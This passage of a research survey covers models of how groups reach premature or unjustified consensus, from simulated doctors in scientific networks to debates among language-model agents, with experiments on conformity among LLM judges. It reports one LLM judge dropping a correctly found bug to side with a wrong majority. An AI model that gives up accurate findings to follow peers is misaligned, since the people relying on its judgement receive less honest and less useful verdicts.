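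Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the theory's decline. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Surgeons had an operation that reduced stomach acid and seemed to work. Doctors had linked stomach trouble to the mind for centuries, and this explanation gained influence during the Second World War, when many soldiers developed ulcers. Many researchers also thought that ulcers had several causes, so they weren't choosing between two theories the way the model's doctors choose between two drugs.

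A more general objection is that a famous mistake reaches more people who might spot the error, as well as more who might believe it. Other researchers had already published a warning about the staining method Palmer used, and he cited their paper.

The search covered one database and one language, and it can't show exactly when the bacterial theory lost its supporters. But it weakens the claim that too much communication led ulcer researchers to give up on the theory too early. They did give up too early, so the case is still an example of premature consensus, but it is no longer good evidence of what causes it. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a replacement.

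### Sparse networks help only with hard questions

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings. For ten agents and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when B's success rate rose from 0.501 to 0.51, and it was zero at 0.525 and above. The advantage also shrank as the groups or the batches got bigger.

The update rule shows why. When B works 50.1% of the time, a typical batch has 501 successes and multiplies the odds that B is better by only 1.008, and 46% of batches have fewer than 500 successes and so count against it. When B works 52.5% of the time, a typical batch multiplies the odds by about 150, and about 5% of batches count against it. A group of doctors can hardly miss evidence that strong, so keeping some of them from seeing it doesn't help.

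The ring's slowness, however, gets worse as groups grow. With 100 agents and B at 0.501, complete networks found the better option in 99.12% of runs and rings found it in every run, but complete networks took 20 rounds on average and rings took 1,977. A research community would need a very good reason to wait about a hundred times longer for less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Sparse networks help only when good data are scarce, and Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that it is odd to respond to a shortage of data by showing people less. They suggest letting everyone see all the data but having some agents keep testing the option that looks worse, or requiring more data before anyone gives up on a theory.

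In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a recent survey of the field, Zollman (2025) agrees that variety matters mainly when a problem is hard. He also reviews experiments in which people searched for good solutions while seeing only some of what others had tried. Limiting information sometimes helped by keeping the group's attempts more varied. In one experiment that Wu and O'Connor describe, teams of six had to build inventions on top of earlier inventions. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced ones, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. Results differ between experiments, and researchers sometimes describe the same experiment differently. Zollman lists a 2012 study by Mason and Watts among those in which limiting information could help, while Wu and O'Connor cite it as finding that limiting information was generally a disadvantage.

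Questions that split a panel of AI agents four to three are presumably more like the hard cases than the easy ones. But in these models, "hard" means only that one option is better by a margin too small to see in a single batch.

### Other ways to keep options alive, and what they cost

On Zollman's later account, a group needs transient diversity, a variety of views that lasts long enough for each to be tested and then gives way to agreement. Sparse links are one source of it. Wu and O'Connor collect several others, many of which would normally count as faults.

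Stubborn scientists keep testing a theory after the first bad results. Scientists with a mild confirmation bias, who are more likely to engage with evidence that fits what they already believe, do much the same. Moderate distrust between two groups can help, because the groups stay independent for longer. Secrecy can also help, but only the people who keep the secrets. In simulations by Wu, company researchers who read everyone else's results and published none of their own tended to reach true beliefs more often. The academics had less evidence, so they spent longer trying inferior options, and the companies learned from the results.

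Wu found a similar pattern when a dominant group ignored evidence from a marginalized one. The marginalized group learned from everybody and was more often right. Nobody should create injustice to get this result, and Wu and O'Connor instead recommend that communities promote the work of people they have tended to ignore.

All of these mechanisms delay agreement, and if the inferior option is a drug, the delay harms patients. The disagreement can also become permanent. In Zollman's later simulations, either stubbornness or sparse links could help a group, but a group with both learned so slowly that it looked as if it would never agree. Strong confirmation bias splits a community into camps that each engage only with the evidence they like. Outsiders can also exploit lingering disagreement. For example, tobacco companies paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking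 was a main cause of lung disease.

Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five ways of avoiding premature agreement, including fewer links, larger communities, stronger initial beliefs and different ways of learning. They found that reducing links was only one way to improve accuracy, and that the improvements often required a lot of resources.

A single gambler can use a less wasteful method. Most of the time she plays the machine that looks best, but with some small probability she tries the other, and she may reduce that probability as she learns more. If scientists did this, they could share all their results and still not lose a good theory. In simulations by Kummerfeld and Zollman, groups of agents that explored a lot did better in complete networks than in rings. Rosenstock and colleagues found that this advantage, too, faded when the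 better option was easier to identify.

Exploring benefits the group but can hurt the explorer's career. A scientist who spends years on an unpromising theory will probably have little to show for it, and would rather a colleague did it. Wu and O'Connor think funders could help by reserving some money for unpopular approaches, or by running a lottery among applications that are good enough. This conflict is less of a problem for the developer of a panel of AI agents, because an agent has no career to protect and will work on whichever option it is assigned.

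### When people act like their neighbours

So far the doctors have always used the drug they think is better. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) gave them a desire to act like their colleagues as well. One of the paper's examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in the 1840s at a Vienna maternity clinic where about 10% of patients died of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% at a neighbouring clinic staffed by trainee midwives. Deaths fell sharply when Semmelweis made his student doctors wash their hands, but other physicians refused to follow him. Another example is Charles Maitland, an 18th-century British physician who had seen a deliberate mild infection protect a child from smallpox in Turkey but hesitated to perform the procedure in front of his colleagues at home.

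In the model, when two options are nearly equal, even a very weak wish to conform can make an agent choose the one it believes is worse. An agent's expected payoff from an option is its estimate of the option's success rate plus w × (a − b), where a is the number of neighbours who chose that option in the last round, b is the number who chose the other one, and w is the strength of the wish to conform. Suppose a doctor in a ring network correctly believes that B works 50.1% of the time and A works 50%, while both her neighbours use A. She expects 0.5 + 2w from A and 0.501 − 2w from B, so she will use A if w is greater than 0.00025. In a complete network of ten, with all nine colleagues using A, she will use A even if w is only 0.00006.

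A doctor who believes in B but uses A also harms her colleagues, because she produces no evidence about B for them to learn from. Weatherall and O'Connor found that conformity generally made communities less likely to reach an accurate consensus. Some networks also became permanently divided in both belief and action.

Copying can help when each agent starts with independent and fairly reliable information, because adopting the majority's view pools that information. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, by contrast, the agents start with random beliefs and can see each other's data directly, so copying adds little information and can stop the group from producing more. A panel of AI agents could be in either position. The first answers of seven independent models might be worth pooling, but seven copies of one model have much less independent information to pool.

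### When neither option is better

In all of these models, one option is assumed to be better, and a run counts as a success if the group ends up choosing it, so variety has value only until the group makes that choice. A question such as the one about basic income may have no better option.

Suppose drugs A and B both work exactly half the time, but the doctors assume that B is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. A batch of 1,000 patients has 500 successes on average, and a result of exactly 500 would leave the odds that B is better unchanged. Actual batches typically fall a dozen or so above or below 500, and each deviation shifts the odds a little. The next batch is equally likely to shift them further or back. A doctor's credence therefore wanders until the simulation stops, with no tendency towards the truth.

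Zollman's simulations stop when every agent favours A or when every agent has a credence above 0.9999 that B is better. The table gives the approximate chance that a doctor working alone becomes convinced that B is better under that rule. The estimates use the standard formulas for a random walk between two barriers, with a small adjustment for step size.

| Doctor's initial credence that B is better | Chance of ending with B if B works 50.1% of the time | Chance of ending with B if both drugs work 50% of the time |
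|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 50% |

When the drugs are equally good, a doctor who starts out 99% sure of B is as likely to end up with A as with B, and her patients' results justify neither outcome. A does better overall because of the stopping rule. A doctor abandons B as soon as her credence drops below 0.5, but she counts as having settled on B only when it passes 0.9999. If the programmer changed only the second threshold, lowering it to 0.9, a doctor who began at 0.75 would settle on B about half the time instead of 13% of the time.

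A group has the same problem. Ten doctors in a complete network, with starting credences spread evenly from 0.09 to 0.91, all see the same results, so their odds rise and fall together. They end up unanimous for A about five times out of six and unanimous for B the rest of the time. Someone who saw only the final vote would think the group had discovered something. Doctors in a ring would take longer to agree, but the extra testing would be wasted because neither drug is better.

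Letting the doctors consider a third possibility, that the drugs are equally good, would help, but the evidence would build slowly. On average, it would take about 1.5 million patients on B before the evidence favoured "equal" over "B is better by a tenth of a percentage point" by twenty to one. A panel of AI agents that debates for two or three rounds cannot gather a comparable amount of evidence. If its designers want it to report a tie, they have to make that one of the permitted answers from the beginning.

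In Zollman's later version of the model, agents estimate each drug's success rate separately, so they could come to believe that both work about half the time. But they still have to use whichever drug looks better at the moment, and the simulation still scores them on whether they all find the best one.

The case of equal drugs is also simpler than the council's because the doctors agree on what counts as success. If one agent judges a basic income by how many people it reaches and another by how much the poorest receive, the same trial could be a success for the first and a failure for the second. If both updated perfectly on the results, they would move further apart. That would be reasonable, but a model with one success rate for each option can't represent it.

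### Agents that can hold two theories at once

Each doctor in the bandit model has only a credence that B is better. A scientist with a theory has views about what the theory predicts and a separate view about whether to believe it. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, built a model in which agents hold these views separately. They took the idea from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that the failures of an accepted theory can often be seen only when someone compares it with a rival.

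Their example is an eighteenth-century dispute about burning. Many chemists thought that flammable things contain a substance called phlogiston, which escapes when they burn, so a burnt object should weigh less. According to the rival theory, burning things take in oxygen, so a burnt object can weigh more, as some metals do. In a simplified version of this dispute, simulated agents measure how completely something burns, how much gas it takes up and how its mass changes. The two theories predict the same averages for the first two measurements but opposite changes in mass.

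A "pluralist" agent keeps a set of expectations for each theory and a probability for each theory. After every observation it raises the probability of whichever theory had predicted that observation better. It can communicate with its neighbours in two ways:

- It can share its expectations within each theory, which amounts to telling others "if phlogiston theory is right, expect these measurements".
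- It can share its support for the theories, which amounts to telling others "I think oxygen theory is probably right".

A "monist" agent has only one set of expectations and adjusts them as data come in. It has no record of which theory it is using, so it can change its forecasts but not its theory.

In one experiment, sixteen pluralist agents saw burnt objects lose mass for 80 rounds and then gain it. They favoured phlogiston at first, then switched to oxygen. The switch was slow because the new observations had to outweigh the support that phlogiston had built up. In between, each agent was uncertain about both theories for a time, which Hallgren and colleagues compare to a crisis in science. They measured this uncertainty within each agent, so it differs from stance entropy, which would also be high if half the agents were sure of phlogiston and half of oxygen.

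Another experiment split the sixteen agents into two groups of eight. One group paid attention only to gas uptake and the other only to changes in mass, in a world where burnt objects gained mass. The groups shared their expectations within each theory, and each gave the other's expectations a weight of 5%. When they did not share their support for the theories, the mass group came to favour oxygen and the gas group came to favour phlogiston, even though they were in constant contact. When they also shared their support, both groups came to favour oxygen.

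This disagreement should have ended. The gas group had reached its view without the most important evidence, and nothing in the mass readings supported phlogiston. But the agents never shared the readings themselves. They could exchange forecasts that assumed one theory or the other, and those forecasts did not change the gas group's view.

The last comparison used a complete network of 24 agents. The mass readings again reversed after 80 rounds, but now only four agents could see everything clearly. The other twenty got very weak evidence about gas and mass. They became almost certain of oxygen when agents shared their support for the theories, but without that sharing they did not get that far in the simulation's 600 rounds. Sharing only expectations slightly improved their predictions but moved them towards oxygen even more slowly than no communication did. The twenty changed theory soonest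 when agents shared both, and they also predicted better than when agents shared only their support.

So the agents who lacked good evidence changed their theory mainly because they were told which theory others favoured. That worked well here because the four informed agents were right. But the update rule moves each agent's support a little towards the average of its neighbours', whatever the reasons behind that average, so four confident agents with misleading evidence could pull the others in the wrong direction in the same way.

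The experiments leave out much of what makes theories worth preserving. Hallgren and colleagues supplied both theories at the start, and neither could disappear, so they could not test whether keeping an unpopular theory helps. The agents didn't invent new theories or choose their own experiments, and in every run one of the two theories fitted the current readings better than the other. Still, a pluralist agent could report what it would expect under each theory and how strongly it favours either one, which a doctor in the bandit model could not. The basic income panel would similarly give forecasts that assume people will keep working, forecasts that assume they won't, and a separate statement of how likely each assumption is. Hallgren and colleagues consider it an open question how far language models can keep rival theories apart in this way.

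## Mathematical models of agents that average or copy opinions

Unlike the doctors in the bandit model, debating agents usually have only each other's answers as evidence. Two older kinds of model describe such groups. In one, members average each other's opinions, and in the other they copy them. Both are simple enough that mathematicians can prove where the group's opinions will end up, and researchers have since proved similar results about debates between language models.

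### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot set out the averaging model in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Each member of a group states a probability, then replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's probabilities, giving more weight to the people she trusts more. The group repeats this with the same weights until nobody's probability changes.

Suppose three agents estimate the probability that a basic income would reduce poverty in the city. X starts at 0.8, Y at 0.5 and Z at 0.2. X puts a weight of 0.8 on its own estimate and 0.1 on each of the others. Y and Z each put 0.4 on X's estimate, 0.4 on their own and 0.2 on each other's. After one round of averaging, X's estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.71.

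| | X | Y | Z | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| After one round | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| After two rounds | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Eventually | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

The final number depends only on the opening opinions and each agent's influence. An agent's influence is the sum of the weights that members give it, each multiplied by that member's own influence. Here X has an influence of 2/3 and the others have 1/6 each, so the group ends at 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.65. If X and Z swapped places in the pattern of trust but kept their opinions, the group would end at 0.35. If asked for a yes or no, all three agents would say yes in the first case and no in the second, on the same evidence.

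Agreement is certain if the weights stay fixed, every agent's opinion reaches every other agent (directly or through others), and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. Otherwise, the agents may not agree. For example, two agents that each adopted the other's opinion would swap opinions forever, and two groups that ignored each other could settle on different opinions.

Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner argued in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981) that a rational group should accept the number that repeated averaging leads to. A member who thinks another member's opinion deserves some weight but refuses to move is acting as if it deserved none. The equal weight view is the special case in which all the weights are the same, and the group then reaches its average in a single round.

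One problem is that later rounds count the same opinions again. When Y hears from Z in the second round, Z's number already includes part of X's opinion, which Y has also heard from X. Kelly's objection applies too, since an average is no better than the opinions that went into it. Nobody on the panel started at 0.65, so no one has reasons for that specific number.

Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied a variant called bounded confidence in a 2002 paper, in which agents average only the opinions close enough to their own. For example, a panel might have three agents at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and four at 0.7, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.9. If agents ignore anyone more than 0.2 away, the panel splits after one round into a cluster at 0.2 and another at 0.8, and stays there. If they ignore only those more than 0.4 away, the agents at 0.3 and 0.7 include each other's opinions in their averages, which gradually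 brings the two groups together. After five rounds, all seven agents are at about 0.56.

Disagreement can survive averaging, depending on how far apart the camps are and how tolerant the agents are of different opinions. The model doesn't account for whether a view is reasonable, so a group of astrologers would survive just as well as a group with a defensible view about basic income.

### Copying at random

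Agents that can answer only yes or no cannot move to an average. In the simplest copying model, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and the first adopts the second's answer.

Suppose the basic income panel starts with four yeses and three noes. Yes gains a supporter if the first agent is one of the three noes and the second is one of the four yeses, which happens with probability 3/7 × 4/6 = 2/7. No gains a supporter with probability 4/7 × 3/6, which is also 2/7. The two probabilities are equal at every other split too, so the number of yeses can rise or fall but on average stays the same. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if the best forecast of its future value is its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

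The copying can stop only when everyone agrees, and a run of switches in one direction will eventually produce that agreement. If P is the probability that the panel ends with seven yeses rather than none, the expected final number of yeses is 7 × P. Because the game is fair, this must equal the starting number, 4, so P is 4/7, or about 57%.

In the other 43% of cases, the panel ends up unanimous for the answer that the minority started with. Reaching unanimity on either answer takes about 26 steps on average, including steps in which the two agents already agree. If the panel had counted votes at the start, the result would have been a yes with three agents disagreeing. After the copying, the panel has a unanimous answer that depends partly on luck.

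A slight lean toward one answer strongly affects which answer the panel settles on. If switches to yes are 20% more likely than switches to no, a panel that starts with four yeses ends unanimous for yes 72% of the time, and one that starts with only three does so 58% of the time. The lean therefore matters more than the opening majority in this case. In the physics-based model from *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, individual bias and conformity together lock a panel into a biased consensus when the agents' answers have little randomness. Mixing different kinds of agents makes this less likely.

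### Debate as a martingale

Agents in a peer debate read several answers at once and remember their earlier views. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) built a model with both features and found another martingale.

In their model, each agent has a number of points for each possible answer. An agent with four points for yes and three for no says yes with a probability of 4/7. After every round, it adds one point for each answer it has read, including its own. (In technical terms, the points are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding them is a Bayesian update.)

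Suppose seven copies of one model all start with four points for yes and three for no. If five copies happen to answer yes in the first round and two answer no, each copy then has nine points for yes and five for no, and its belief in yes rises from 0.57 to 0.64. If only three answer yes, its belief falls to 0.50. On average, four copies answer yes, which leaves the belief at 8/14, or 0.57.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition, so the theorem covers the method of Du and colleagues when the agents are copies of one model. Debate among such agents does not change their expected belief in the correct answer. Choi and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement credited to debate comes from having several agents vote.

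Unlike random copying, this process does not guarantee unanimity. The points accumulate, so each new round changes the shared belief less, and the belief settles somewhere between 0 and 1. In the example, it typically ends about 0.15 above or below 0.57, and it ends below 0.5 in roughly three debates out of ten. The council could therefore get a different answer by rerunning the debate with the same seven copies.

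To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues measured the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed roughly level on most sets, but with one model it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic, so the martingale model is only an approximation.

The condition fails when the agents start with different beliefs. Suppose each agent has ten points, with eight for yes if it is one of the four yes agents and two for yes if it is one of the three no agents. The expected first round has 3.8 yeses, which moves the no agents from 0.20 to 0.34 and the yes agents from 0.80 to 0.69. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if every agent has the same number of points and reads all the others, and here its expected value stays at 0.54. The disagreement still shrinks, whatever the agents say to each other, because every agent adds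 the same seven points in each round. The camps stay six yes points apart while each agent's total grows from 10 to 17 to 24, so the gap in belief falls from 0.60 to 0.35 to 0.25.

Choi and colleagues also looked for ways to make debate raise expected accuracy, which stays constant in a martingale. Accuracy rose a lot when agents kept any correct answer they had given, but this requires an answer key. In place of the key, they used the majority's answer. In one version, each agent adopts that answer with a probability of 30% in every round and otherwise revises as usual. This raised average accuracy in five-round debates from 71% to 76%, slightly below the 77% from a vote with no debate.

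On the basic income panel, that rule would remove dissent. Even if the three agents that answered no would otherwise never have changed their minds, there would be only a 4% chance that all three still answered no after three rounds.

### Why repeated answers outweigh the question

The earlier theory in *Multi-LLM Debate* explains how agents can move towards the majority rather than just drift. Estornell and Liu suppose that an agent uses the question and its peers' answers to infer a "latent concept", roughly a way of understanding the question, and then answers accordingly.

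For basic income, one concept might be that the city should reach as many people as possible, and another that it should do the most for the poorest. Suppose an agent with the first concept answers yes 80% of the time and an agent with the second answers yes 20% of the time. Each yes that an agent reads multiplies the odds it gives the first concept by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each no divides them by 4. An agent that began undecided and read four yeses and three noes would favor the first concept at odds of four to one. If it read forty yeses and thirty noes, the same proportions, the odds would be 4^10, or about a million to one.

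This happens because the agent treats every answer as independent evidence, even when the answers come from copies of one model. The number of agents in each camp therefore also determines which priority the panel adopts, although the size of a camp is not a reason to care more about reach than about the poorest.

Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round of debate changes the concept they find most likely approaches zero. They also prove that as similar answers multiply, the concept behind them comes to determine the next answer regardless of the other answers and the question. Both results are limits for very large numbers, so they don't show that a panel of seven agents must behave this way. Experiments are needed to measure how often actual models follow a majority.

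### What gets lost when only agreement survives

A debate can also lose information when someone summarizes it. The revised version of *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a judge who reads only the points on which both agents agree can never do better than one who reads the full exchange, if both judges make the best possible use of what they read.

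The proof uses a standard result called the data-processing inequality. If a program produces a summary from a transcript and nothing else, the summary cannot contain more information about an unknown fact than the transcript did. In symbols, with Y for the fact, M for the messages, S for the summary and X₀ for the agents' opening explanations:

I(Y; S | X₀) ≤ I(Y; M | X₀)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The bar means "for someone who already knows X₀". Intuitively, a judge with the full transcript could delete the disagreements herself, so having them cannot hurt an ideal judge.

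In one example, two agents check a cost estimate for the basic income that has a 50% chance of containing an error. They agree that the addition is right, whether or not there is an error. One agent objects to the population figure in 80% of cases with an error and 10% of cases without one, while the other always accepts it. A judge who knows whether the first agent objected can be right 85% of the time. If she sees only a summary of the points they agree on, she can do no better than guess.

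Losing a disagreement doesn't always lead to more wrong decisions. If the disagreement would only have lowered the judge's confidence from 90% to 80%, she would make the same decision without it. The council would still want to know about the disagreement, because lower confidence might be a reason to start with a trial in one district.

The theorem is about an ideal judge, and a real judge might be misled by weak objections or lose track of a long transcript. Chen and colleagues also do not claim that seeking consensus is worse than no debate. The points that survive may include something neither agent said at the start.

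### A proof that debate beats voting

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion from Choi and colleagues. They use the same latent concepts as Estornell and Liu but add assumptions about which concept is right:

- One true concept makes correct answers more likely than any other concept does.
- The question itself fits the true concept better than it fits the others.
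- No agent rules out any concept completely.
- Given a concept, the agents' answers are independent.
- At least one opening answer fits the true concept better than any other.

They argue from these that a good opening answer makes the true concept seem more likely to the other agents, who then give better answers that make it seem more likely still. After enough rounds, the final vote should be right more often than a vote taken at the start.

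Two steps in the proof are too weak to support the conclusion. The first theorem compares a round that contains a good answer with a round that doesn't. One right answer among six wrong ones may well lead to a better next round than seven wrong ones would, but the panel could still get worse from one round to the next. The proof also assumes the opening vote is about as accurate as the average agent, but a vote is usually more accurate than that. If seven independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time, and a majority of 101 such agents is right about 98% of the time. Debate would have to improve on the vote, which is much harder than improving on the average agent.

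Hu and colleagues also found mixed results. Debate beat voting on all six question sets with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy on one set from 81.8% to 74.0%.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconcile the two theories. They argue that debate is neutral when the agents are symmetric and helps when at least one opening answer is correct and can draw the other agents towards it. In their method, one agent therefore works alone and consults others only when the probabilities behind its answer suggest it is unsure.

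A correct opening answer is not enough by itself to move the agents towards it on average. If seven copies each have a 4/7 chance of being right, at least one of them is right 99.7% of the time, but in Choi and colleagues' model their debate is still a martingale, because right and wrong answers each add one point. Hu and colleagues instead assume that the question itself favours the true concept, so the agents have a reason to move towards it that doesn't depend on how many peers hold it.

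Two other papers describe similar ways to break the martingale. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents give more weight to confident answers, which helps if those answers are more likely to be correct. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training improves each agent's private critique of what it has read, and belief in the right answer rises as long as the critique favours it. Both methods need some signal of which answer is right.

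### If there is no right answer

An open question provides no such signal, so any agreement has to come from the exchange itself, as Qian points out. Most theorems about debate define success as reaching the correct answer, so it matters which of them depend on a correct answer existing.

Neither the results on averaging and copying nor the martingale theorem depends on the question having a correct answer. Choi and colleagues state the theorem for the correct answer, but the proof works for any answer. For a question about basic income, the theorem implies that debate among identical agents has no overall tendency towards yes or no, although any single debate may move either way.

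Their case for voting is harder to apply to open questions. They prove that as the number of agents grows, a majority vote becomes almost certain to pick the answer the agents are most inclined to give, which is useful if that answer is correct. If each copy of a model has a 4/7 chance of answering yes, the majority answer is yes 65% of the time with seven copies and about 93% of the time with 101. On an open question, the extra copies would only make one model's slight preference look like a settled verdict. A council that used voting would need to see the vote count and know that it measures the model's inclination.

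Estornell and Liu's two results about similar agents and similar answers also hold for questions without a correct answer. Their theorem that accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception applies only to questions with a correct answer, because otherwise the agents can't be mistaken.

The data-processing inequality holds for any unknown, so Y could be whether well-informed specialists would disagree about basic income, or which priority leads to which recommendation, instead of the correct answer. A summary that keeps only the agreed points can't contain more information about either than the full exchange, and will often contain much less. An ideal judge's error rate is also still well defined, as long as someone could in principle check her answer to the new question.

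Hu and colleagues' proof depends most on the assumption that there is a right answer. They allow that a question may have several valid concepts, and acknowledge that their assumption of one true concept might hold less well when a task is highly ambiguous. If reaching more people and helping the poorest are both defensible priorities, no single concept is the true one. But the agents would still multiply the odds after each answer they read, and could become nearly certain of one priority without good reason.

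None of these models contains arguments that agents could assess on their merits, so they offer a useful comparison with real panels by showing how much agreement can come from numbers, trust and chance alone. An experimenter could give a panel of seven agents the same arguments twice, once with four agents starting at yes and once with four starting at no, and repeat both versions many times. If the agents copied at random, yes would win 57% of the debates in the first version and 43% in the second. If they responded only to the arguments, yes would win equally often in both versions.

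## Experiments on questions with known answers

The experiments in this section used questions with a right answer, such as whether a computer program works or what treatment a patient needs. They make it easier to tell why agents come to agree, but they can't show directly how debate affects disagreement on a question like the one about basic income.

An agent may change its answer for several reasons. Reconsideration is a change it would have made if asked again. Conformity is a change towards its peers' answers when it would otherwise have kept its own. Persuasion is a change in response to an argument. Any of these can turn a 4–3 vote into 7–0. Many of the models in these experiments are small or a few years old, so the exact percentages matter less than how they differ between conditions.

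### Seven judges and 600 programs

Shu's panel had one model from each of seven companies: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-max, GLM-5-Turbo, Kimi-K2.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.6. Each model first judged the 600 programs alone in a blind round. In each of three debate rounds, each model saw the other six models' latest verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, without names and in random order.

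On the 291 programs that Shu could follow through every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in the first debate round, and the next two rounds together added only about four points. The judges changed 11.8% of their verdicts in the first debate round and 0.1% in the third. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge disagreed with it on 16 of those. Afterwards, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and no judge disagreed with it on any of them.

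When a judge changed its verdict in the first debate round, it moved towards the majority of its peers 96.3% of the time. To test whether this was conformity, Shu also ran the round with less information. One version asked the judges to look again carefully but showed them nothing from their peers. Another showed the peers' real verdicts without the reasoning. A third showed invented verdicts, drawn at random with an 82% chance of "correct" (about the judges' own rate) and paired with stock sentences. The table covers the 280 programs with usable replies in every version.

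| What the judges saw before answering again | Programs with a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|
| Blind round, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Nothing from their peers | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Peers' real verdicts, no reasons | 89.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

When seven different models each reconsidered their verdicts alone, they mostly ended up agreeing, and this was enough to produce about four fifths of the increase in agreement. Showing them their peers' reasons as well as their peers' verdicts led to unanimous verdicts on only 12 more programs. Even that increase may not be due to persuasion, because the prompts with reasons were also longer.

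The peers did influence which way the judges moved. When the verdicts were random, 89.5% of changes still went towards the random majority. This did little harm only because most of the programs were correct and most of the random verdicts were also "correct". In one real debate, a judge that had correctly found a bug gave in and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

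The effects of reconsideration and of peers' verdicts overlap, so we can't attribute 80% of the agreement in the real debate to reconsideration and the rest to peers. Judges who saw random verdicts were also answering for a second time, yet they agreed less than judges who saw no verdicts. Peers' verdicts can evidently redirect changes that judges would have made anyway.

### The programs that dropped out

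Shu had to drop a program as soon as any judge gave a reply without a readable verdict, and more than half of the 600 programs dropped out this way. Programs that had closely divided the judges were more likely to drop out. Of the 277 that did so in the first debate round, 31.1% had split the panel four to three in the blind round, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. Shu compared the same programs throughout, because comparing all 600 before the debate with those left afterwards would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points.

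Most of the unreadable replies came from Doubao-Seed-1.6. Without it, unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, and a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems had a similar result. But only 10 of the 291 programs began with a four-to-three split, so the experiment provides little evidence about panels as closely divided as the one on basic income.

An experiment by Shu suggests that outside evidence is more useful before a debate than after it. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the program being judged against a fifth of its tests. Before the debate, this could correct the majority's verdict on two programs. After a single round of debate, it changed no verdicts, because almost every majority was too large for one vote to overturn.

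### Separating the causes agent by agent

Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice exam questions, and kept 1,040 questions on which the copies' first answers disagreed. Each copy answered these again in three conversations that all started from its first answer. In one it saw nothing from its peers, in another it saw their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

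An agent that changed its answer without seeing its peers' answers counted as reconsidering. If it kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing what the others had chosen, it counted as conforming. If it switched only when it also saw their reasoning, that was the closest the experiment came to persuasion.

| What it took to change the agent's answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
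|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The first row is 37% of all 5,200 cases, and the second is 29.3% of the 3,277 cases that stayed the same when the agent was alone. The changes that required reasoning were slightly more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. However, the agents that made these changes had already kept their answers twice, so they aren't typical of all agents that read an argument.

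The counts also understate how well agents chose between right and wrong peers, because an agent can't copy a right answer that nobody gave. Among the agents that started wrong and stuck to their answer alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that started wrong and had at least one correct peer with agents that started right, adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. In this comparison, helpful changes were more common than harmful ones. When agents saw only their peers' answers, about 33% of those that started wrong adopted a correct answer, and 24% of those that started right adopted a wrong one. When they also saw their peers' reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%.

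The number of correct peers still strongly affected the agents' answers. In a further test, Hao and colleagues took 250 agents that had started wrong and controlled what their four peers answered. The share of agents that gave the right answer was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The question was the same each time and the peers gave no reasons, so only the answers shown and the number of peers giving each could have caused the difference. On an underdetermined question, the same sensitivity to numbers would favour whichever side happened to be larger.

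Debate did not make the panel's final answer more accurate than private reflection did. Across all 4,900 questions in the sample, a majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at first, and 77.35% of the time both after the agents reflected alone and after they read each other's reasoning. This fits the martingale result, in which debate doesn't change expected accuracy. The debate also used 57% more tokens, the word fragments companies charge for when people use their models.

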